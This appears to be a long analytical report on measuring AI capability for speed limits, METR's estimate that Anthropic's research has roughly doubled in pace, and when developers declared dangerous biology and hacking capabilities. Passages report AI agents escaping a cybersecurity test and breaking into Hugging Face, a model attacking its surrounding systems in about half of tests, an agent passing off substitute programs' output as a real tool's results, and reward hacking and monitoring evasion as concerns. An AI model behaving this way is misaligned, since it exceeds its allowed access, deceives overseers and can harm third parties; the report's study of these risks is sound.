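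Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models directly. It already used the same tokens as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. For a wider agreement, companies would need text that none of their models had trained on, perhaps held by an outside evaluator. They would also have to agree on the kind of text, because a company whose models specialize in code would look more advanced if tested on code than on novels.

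### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures, released Anthropic's own, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

The main limitation of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his reply.

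| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same log-perplexity but are 22 points apart on the index. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

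Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch's public one. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the adaptation, Anthropic added many benchmarks of its own, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Claude Fable 5 gets 169.9 on Anthropic's version and 161 on Epoch's, so an agreement to stop at 170 would have to specify the version. The difference doesn't weaken Kaplan's comparison, because he used the same version for all the models.

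Loss and the index have shown progress speeding up at different times, so anyone who relied on only one of them would have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly moved. In 2026, log-perplexity began to fall about seven times as fast, without a comparable acceleration in the index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

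Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training as one weakness of his proposal, and he wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements, so the disagreement is about how much weight to give perplexity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had raised the same problem of overlooking later training in laws aimed at the scale of pretraining. Companies were then turning to reasoning methods, and pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits. The sharp drop in OpenAI's log-perplexity in 2026 suggests that pretraining was not reaching its limits, so a rule that covered only reasoning methods would also have been a mistake.

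Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. Companies usually want good scores, but under a limit they would want their models to seem less capable than they are. A developer could change how it adjusts the model's learning at the end of pretraining, or add a second training goal that worsens next-token predictions without hurting the finished product. This would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results to get a low score on an index of useful abilities.

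That protection is weaker for models a company uses only for its own research, because there are no customers to disappoint. The company could report results from a setting that gives the model little time to think, then allow it more time when using it internally. Outsiders would need enough access to catch this, which is one reason Kaplan supports evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.

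Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the misalignment scores (lower is better) that Kaplan cites for four recent Claude models. They fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as early evidence that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align.

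Four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests, which may partly explain why it behaved well. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more unwritten reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well. Neither company has shown which risk is greater. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) draws attention to a further problem in Kaplan's reply, that companies held back by a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train and then advance quickly when it was lifted.

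Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements: an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much people are still involved. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic had already published some measurements of this kind in September. They covered how much of its research Claude leads, how well the company supervises its AI agents and how much computing power it devotes to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In one week in July, safety work received 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development.

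None of these would be as simple as a cap on computing power, but such a cap is now a poor substitute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable available. California and New York use that number to decide which models their main AI safety laws cover. Aguirre's proposed cap is ten times higher, so those models used less than a tenth of what it would allow.

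### What a limit needs from a score

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets two requirements for a definition that could help limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts must agree on how the definition applies.

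A score used as a limit should be hard to lower without making the model less useful. IQ-style puzzles fall far short of this standard. If governments banned models that scored above 130, a company could train its model to do poorly on matrix puzzles and lose almost nothing of value. Log-perplexity is better because companies can't easily do without good pretraining, though they can recover some of the lost ability through reinforcement learning. An index of useful abilities is harder to evade, but it is also more difficult to agree on because someone has to choose the benchmarks and replace them as models master them.

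Any limit also has to allow for error. The upper end of Fable 5's confidence interval was 8 points above its estimated score. With that much uncertainty, a company that wanted to be confident of staying below 180 would have to stop at about 172. At the rate of progress between GPT-5 and Fable 5, an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue for a smaller margin, and evaluators would need better measurements to justify one.

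Using two scores together would catch more models. A rule that applied to any model with a log-perplexity below 0.89 or a score above 145 on Anthropic's index would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3, but not o1, which scored 142.5. There would also be more false alarms, because a model could trigger the rule in two ways. That seems acceptable if the consequence is a closer examination, but less so if it is a ban.

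Neither score would measure whether people could still control the model. Altman and Brockman suggest that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor AI, which is closer to that question. Evaluators could test this by hiding misbehavior in a model's work and recording how often human overseers find it using their normal tools. Unlike an IQ or a log-perplexity, this test would compare AI with the people responsible for it.

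The timing of the measurement matters too. In November, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's internal index, while an unreleased model that its staff were using scored 186.3. A limit that applied only at release would not have covered the more capable model. Log-perplexity has an advantage here because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and before anyone uses the model.

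## Whether human parity speeds up AI research

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about perplexity, but both worry about AI speeding up its own development. By Good's argument, this will happen once machines can match the best designers of AI. Part of this prediction can now be checked, because in 2026 outsiders studied the pace of progress inside a leading AI company. Parity would be a turning point if development sped up only when AI matched human researchers, but one stage in a gradual process if development sped up earlier and kept speeding up as AI helped more.

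### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

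METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and said it would not be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

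The result also depends on models that the public can't use, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the released models, someone could argue that progress jumped once when Claude Mythos appeared and then continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included. The distinction matters because a single jump could be a one-time gain, like the help photocopiers gave to people designing photocopiers, while a feedback loop would keep raising the rate of progress.

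METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, because the index is weighted toward work that is easy to check. Epoch AI found in November that none of six recent models did any of Epoch's own, less tidy tasks to the standard it expects of employees. But METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show competitors how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*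 (2026).

Zvi infers from the redactions that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about what it meant. The public has the judgment of informed people with no obvious reason to exaggerate, which is stronger evidence than a company's word but much weaker than a result others can reproduce.

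### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Progress could double for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, such as a company buying more chips, hiring better people or finding a good idea. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's scores first seemed to be rising faster, Todd listed several such explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and might just have caught up. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it might also have been an unusually large model, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing model size at that rate.

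METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It can't be precise because nobody can observe how Anthropic's year would have gone without Claude. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

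Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person is different from speeding up a company.

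People can also work much faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its survey of AI use, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day. She seems to have saved a day, but without AI she would not have made the chart at all.

Counting code has a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure implies that a researcher's total output more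 than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. That is a strong assumption, since AI can easily write more code than a job needs, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

### What Amdahl's law implies for partial parity

By August 2026, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development work and taking part in more than 90 percent. Amdahl's law, a formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computing inspired, shows how much each kind of help could speed up the whole. It extends the simpler formula for automating part of science, 1 / (1 − p), by counting the time AI takes over its share p of the work:

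speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here s is how many times faster AI does its share of the work. If AI does 90 percent of a 100-day job 100 times faster, the human part still takes 10 days and the AI part takes 0.9 days. The total is 10.9 days, so the job gets done only about 9 times as fast.

| Share of the work AI affects | How much faster that share becomes | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | Instant | 1.35 times |
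| 50 percent | 12 times | 1.8 times |
| 90 percent | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90 percent | 100 times | 9 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 50 times |
| 100 percent | 100 times | 100 times |

If Claude doubled the speed of the 90 percent of work it takes part in, Anthropic's research would be about 1.8 times as fast, which is what METR's central guesses imply for AI's contribution. The work Claude leads can't account for METR's estimate by itself, because even if that work took no time, research would be at most about 1.35 times as fast. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing entirely on its own.

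The employees' figure of 12 is also less strange if it applies to only half the work. Doing that half twelve times as fast gives the same overall speedup of 1.8, because the other half then takes up nearly all the time.

These calculations are rough. Anthropic's percentages describe shares of work, which may not match shares of time. If Claude leads the easiest jobs, and people were doing those in parallel with slower ones, finishing them sooner may not make a new model arrive any earlier. Doubling researchers' output may also produce less than double the progress, since ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on computing power. AI would then have to help more than the table implies. On the other hand, the formula assumes that people keep doing the same research, and AI may enable projects that nobody would have attempted without it.

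Still, the formula shows how a company can double its research speed with machines that can't replace its researchers. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic argued there that the risk was very low because its model couldn't automate research, but research could speed up substantially well before full automation.

The bottom of the table also offers some support for the idea of a turning point. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the speed from 9 times to 50, and automating the last 1 percent doubles it again. If AI is already very fast at everything else, automating the last few human tasks increases the speed more than automating most of the earlier ones did. Progress could therefore speed up steeply near full parity in AI research, even though some acceleration comes long before it.

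### Whether AI can choose good experiments

The tasks that remain for people are probably the ones that need judgment. Researchers call this judgment "research taste", and it includes picking a problem, designing experiments and working out what the results mean. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls far short when it has to choose the goals.

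*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems typical of current AI research and recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the model being tested decided only which experiments to run and what to conclude. A separate AI agent, the same one throughout, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

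The measure of efficiency was how much experimental computing a model needed to equal the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if scores rise slowly near the end of an attempt, because a slightly better researcher can then reach a given score much sooner. But the three-month figure matters less to a company that cares about the best result it can eventually get.

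Extending the three-month trend backwards suggests that AI matched these experts in about June 2026, and that the best model in December 2025 was only about a quarter as efficient as they were. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration as starting in October 2025. If both estimates are roughly right, progress sped up months before AI could match experts even at this part of research. However, METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a lot in those first months, which complicates the comparison.

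TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can pick a good one. Evidence on that is less favorable to AI. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, in Times Higher Education, describes a study in which 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks researching themes that people had chosen. The agents picked their own hypotheses and published 936 papers. In blind comparisons, their papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigor and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Some 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents'.

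*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what people published in 2026. The models did about as well as people on broad directions but far worse on concrete approaches. The test is biased because it would count a brilliant idea that nobody published as a miss.

Human parity is hard even to define in AI research, because experts disagree. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose the better of two research proposals, and estimated that they agreed with its benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time, even though it had selected cases on which people tended to agree. Guessing would get 50 percent.

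### Forecasts of full automation, and what could delay it

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

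The first milestone concerns the best members of one occupation, so it comes close to the standard that Good's argument needs, while the second concerns breadth. Neither is human-level intelligence in the ordinary sense. Keeping them separate allows for the possibility that AI transforms its own development while it is still worse than experts at other work. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast is only as reliable as that kind of estimate.

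OpenAI has a later target and says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, and the evidence on choosing research problems gives some reason to doubt that.

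Sceptics of a rapid acceleration mostly argue that computing power would limit it. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for experiments, and each serious experiment needs 1,000 of them for a week. It can run ten a week, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million copies of an AI researcher. More researchers could think harder about which ten to run, but at some point extra thought stops helping and they have to run the experiments. *Research is exploration* adds that researchers' judgment about what to try may go out of date as a field moves on. If so, AI would have to keep running experiments to learn what works, and couldn't get all the judgment it needs by reading.

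Better judgment can make up for some of the shortage of computing. If a researcher can get the same result with 2.3 times less computing, that helps as much as having 2.3 times as many chips, at least on problems like those in TasteVal. The AI Futures Project argued similarly in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, that progress would run into sharply diminishing returns unless AI got better at choosing experiments. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much better than the best people AI can become at this kind of judgment, which nobody has measured.

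METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence that a lack of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view changed several times as it learned more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant. The finding is evidence against an imminent halt, but a bottleneck could still slow progress enough to keep the speedup at two or three times instead of fifty.

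### What would count for or against parity as a trigger

Evaluators could test whether parity triggers faster progress by tracking, at several companies, how well AI does each part of AI research compared with human researchers and how fast new models improve. Parity would look like a trigger if the pace of improvement hardly changed while AI went from half as good as researchers to nearly as good, then jumped when AI matched them. The evidence would be stronger if companies reached parity at different times and each sped up when it did. Data from one company, such as Anthropic, would not be enough, because other things may have changed there in the same year.

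If the pace rises gradually as AI takes on more work, parity is only one point along the way. METR's findings look more like this, since Anthropic appears to have doubled its speed while people still choose the goals and AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The turning-point view would be weaker still if AI matched the best researchers at every part of the job and progress still ran at only two or three times its old rate. The main limit would then be something other than researchers' ability, most likely computing power.

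Parity with the average person on an IQ-style test does badly by any of these standards. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, a month after Claude 3 passed 100 on the public Mensa test. But Epoch links the faster progress to reasoning models, which arrived along with more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. These are changes in how people built AI. A fourth measure that Epoch checked showed no acceleration. Anthropic's later speedup started about a year and a half after Claude 3's score.

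A measured doubling of the pace can serve as a trigger, as it does in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In August Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, but the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

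Better measurements may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Measuring also takes time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and a company working at double speed would make 22 weeks of progress at its former pace in that time. A trigger that requires proof of acceleration will therefore come late, so it would be safer to act on an earlier sign, such as the share of research that AI leads.

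## Dangerous capabilities before and after models passed the human average

Claude 3 passed 100, the human average, on the public Mensa Norway test in March 2024. Developers issued their first warning of serious danger 14 months later, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since issued several more. If serious danger had begun when AI matched the average person on IQ-style tests, the first warning should have come sooner.

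| Date | IQ-type tests | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | | Researchers report that a drug-design model proposed thousands of toxic molecules |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 passes 100 on the public test | |
| April 2025 | o3 scores 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished set | |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons |
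| July 2025 | | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro scores about 130 on the unpublished set | |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 scores 136 on the unpublished set | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
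| September 2026 | | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| November 2026 | | Anthropic decides that it has met its threshold for automated AI research |

The right-hand column mostly records when companies made a judgment, which may not be when a model gained the ability. Companies may act early out of caution, or late because they haven't run the right test. They also couldn't declare that a model had reached a threshold before they had defined one. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

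### Biology in 2025

Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The safeguards included filters that block help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defines the threshold for these safeguards as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

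Anthropic acted because it could no longer show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, as it had for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Part of the evidence was a trial on acquiring biological weapons that compared people with and without the model's help. *Claude 4*, a set of notes on the model's safety report, gives the scores as 63 percent with Opus 4 and 25 percent without it, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic's limit was 2.8-fold, which would have required a score of 70 percent. Each score had a margin of error of 13 points, so the trial couldn't show whether Opus 4 exceeded the limit.

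Two months later, OpenAI also took a precaution by treating ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and use a computer, as High in biology. It was the first model OpenAI had treated that way. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but the company's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several improvements could put a model over the threshold even if each one looked minor.

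The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments. Even GPT-4o scored above the average human baseline on these questions, although it had scored lower than 99 percent of people on the Wechsler visual puzzles. The agent did improve on very hard biology questions that required many sources, answering four of ten, while o3 averaged 1.5.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of its mistakes could have led even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work.

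### Hacking from High to Critical

Hacking ability developed on a different schedule. In April 2025, o3 became the first model to score above 130 on the public Mensa test. Three months later, OpenAI still rated both o3 and ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity. In one of its tests, models had to break into the simulated network of a small online shop and steal sensitive data. None succeeded, even when given a rough plan of the attack.

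By November 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach High soon, and in February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks that did severe harm had all required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently enough to repeat it or avoid detection. OpenAI tested its models for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests.

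GPT-5.3-Codex improved only slightly on its predecessor. It was no better at finding flaws in competition problems, and it scored 90 percent on the consistency test, up from 87. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so this model's rating was also a precaution.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy had no formal threshold for hacking, and the company found no catastrophic hacking ability in the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, to build attacks as a step-change over earlier models. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving the model only to selected partners, who used it to secure important software.

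On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical, and on September 1 it confirmed the rating. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from OpenAI's launch page and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in a browser engine into attacks (ExploitBench) | 78.5 percent | 100 percent |
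| The same for a much larger range of software (ExploitGym) | 30.3 percent | 42.4 percent |
| Attacks using flaws that became public in June to August 2026 | 5.5 percent | 39 percent |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt | 55.9 percent | 88 percent |
| Breaking through software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products, as tested by the security company Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

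The perfect score is less informative than it looks because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. The test with recent flaws avoids this problem, but it exaggerates Astra's lead over Sol because Sol hit a limit on the number of turns. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5 percent, which reduces Astra's lead from seven times Sol's score to about three and a half times.

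OpenAI's experts weren't allowed to give Astra any ideas when it attacked a real browser and operating system. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system took at most 12 hours. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems, and the two products OpenAI describes are weak evidence for "many". Still, waiting for more successful break-ins would not have been the cautious choice.

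### A break-in and a pause in training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI says Astra was not involved and that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

The company paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until stricter safety and security requirements were in place. It restarted a large run on August 28.

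The break-in depended on the models' behavior as well as their ability. OpenAI later recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in about half of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra was the better hacker, so a rule based only on hacking ability would have wrongly ranked it as the greater risk for this kind of attack.

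### Systems that cannot take an IQ test

A system can be dangerous without any general intelligence. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with a drug-design model that normally steered away from toxic molecules. When the researchers had it look for them, it proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The model couldn't read text or solve matrix puzzles, and the experiment took place two years before any language model scored above 100 on an IQ-style test.

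The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Making them would have required ingredients, equipment and a chemist's skill, and many of the candidates might not have worked. The experiment is therefore evidence that a narrow system can supply ideas for dangerous molecules, which are only one part of what an attacker needs.

Today's biological design tools are similar. They predict how a protein will behave or suggest DNA sequences with a desired property, and researchers use them mainly for medicine and basic science. They are still far better than general AI at some of this work. OpenAI compared DNA designs from Astra, a general model, with those from Ledidi, a free and fairly simple design program, and Astra's won only 11 percent of the time. A separate program scored the designs, so the result doesn't show how they would perform in a living cell. Still, a policy that covered only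 general models would miss specialized tools that did better on this task.

General AI may matter here mostly because it makes narrow tools easier to use. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent couldn't install or run a protein-design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and passed off their results as the tool's. Fourteen months later, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran more advanced tests on Astra. It was the first model SecureBio had tested that could produce usable protein designs within the tests' limits on time and computing. Astra could also rebuild specialized biology models from published papers, and the rebuilt versions averaged 83 percent of the originals' performance. People may soon be able to use narrow tools that once required a specialist by giving instructions to a general model.

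### Whether anything happened at 100

No developer declared a dangerous capability within a year of March 2024. The declarations for biology came 14 and 16 months after that date. In cybersecurity, the declaration of High capability came after 23 months and Critical after 30. If danger jumped at a score of 100, the developers' tests did not detect the jump.

An IQ of 130 on the public test looks like a better marker for the biology declarations, since o3 reached it one month before Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 and three months before OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent. The High rating in cybersecurity came ten months after o3's score. On the unpublished puzzles, some model had passed 100 by April 2025, just before the biology declarations, and the first score of about 130 came shortly before the High rating in cybersecurity. Someone who could choose between two tests and two scores could make almost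 any of the declarations appear to follow a milestone.

The timing of model releases could also explain why some of these dates fall close together. A new leading model sets records on puzzles and prompts its developer to run safety tests, so records and warnings would both tend to come soon after major releases, even if solving matrix puzzles had nothing to do with skill in biology or hacking.

### Whether general scores and dangerous abilities rise together

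Scores on general tests and dangerous capabilities have clearly risen together over several years. The models of 2026 are much better than those of 2023 at puzzles, virology questions and hacking. Developers rely on this relationship when they use general tests to decide how closely to examine a new model, a practice the Frontier Model Forum supports.

General scores and dangerous capabilities are much less closely connected from one model to the next. Astra was more than three times as good as Sol at attacks using recent flaws, though the two had almost the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index. They hardly differed in biological design. On a test of predicting which altered viral shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529. Astra also stayed below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level in biology.

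*Claude Mythos Preview*, a forum post, gives another example. Mythos scored 94.6 percent on difficult science questions, up from 91.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though scores so close to the maximum hide some of the improvement. On a hard software engineering test, the score rose from 53.4 to 77.8 percent. In several hundred attempts to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos 181 times. General ability rose, but far less than the ability to attack a browser.

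A steady improvement can produce a jump like this if a task has many steps and all of them must succeed. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is:

P(success) = qⁿ

If an attack takes ten steps, a model that gets each one right 60 percent of the time succeeds in about 0.6 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds in 35 percent. Improving the success rate at each step by half therefore makes complete attacks nearly 60 times as common. Real attacks are messier, since a model can retry a failed step, but Cheng and colleagues worried most about Mythos's ability to combine separate pieces into complete attacks. The point at which success jumps depends on the length and difficulty of the task, and there is no reason for it to coincide with a model matching the average person on puzzles.

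### Why a lack of catastrophes proves little

No AI-assisted attack has yet caused a catastrophe. This does not show that the companies' warnings were wrong, because the companies added safeguards when they issued them. If the safeguards work, there would probably be no catastrophe even if the models were dangerous without them.

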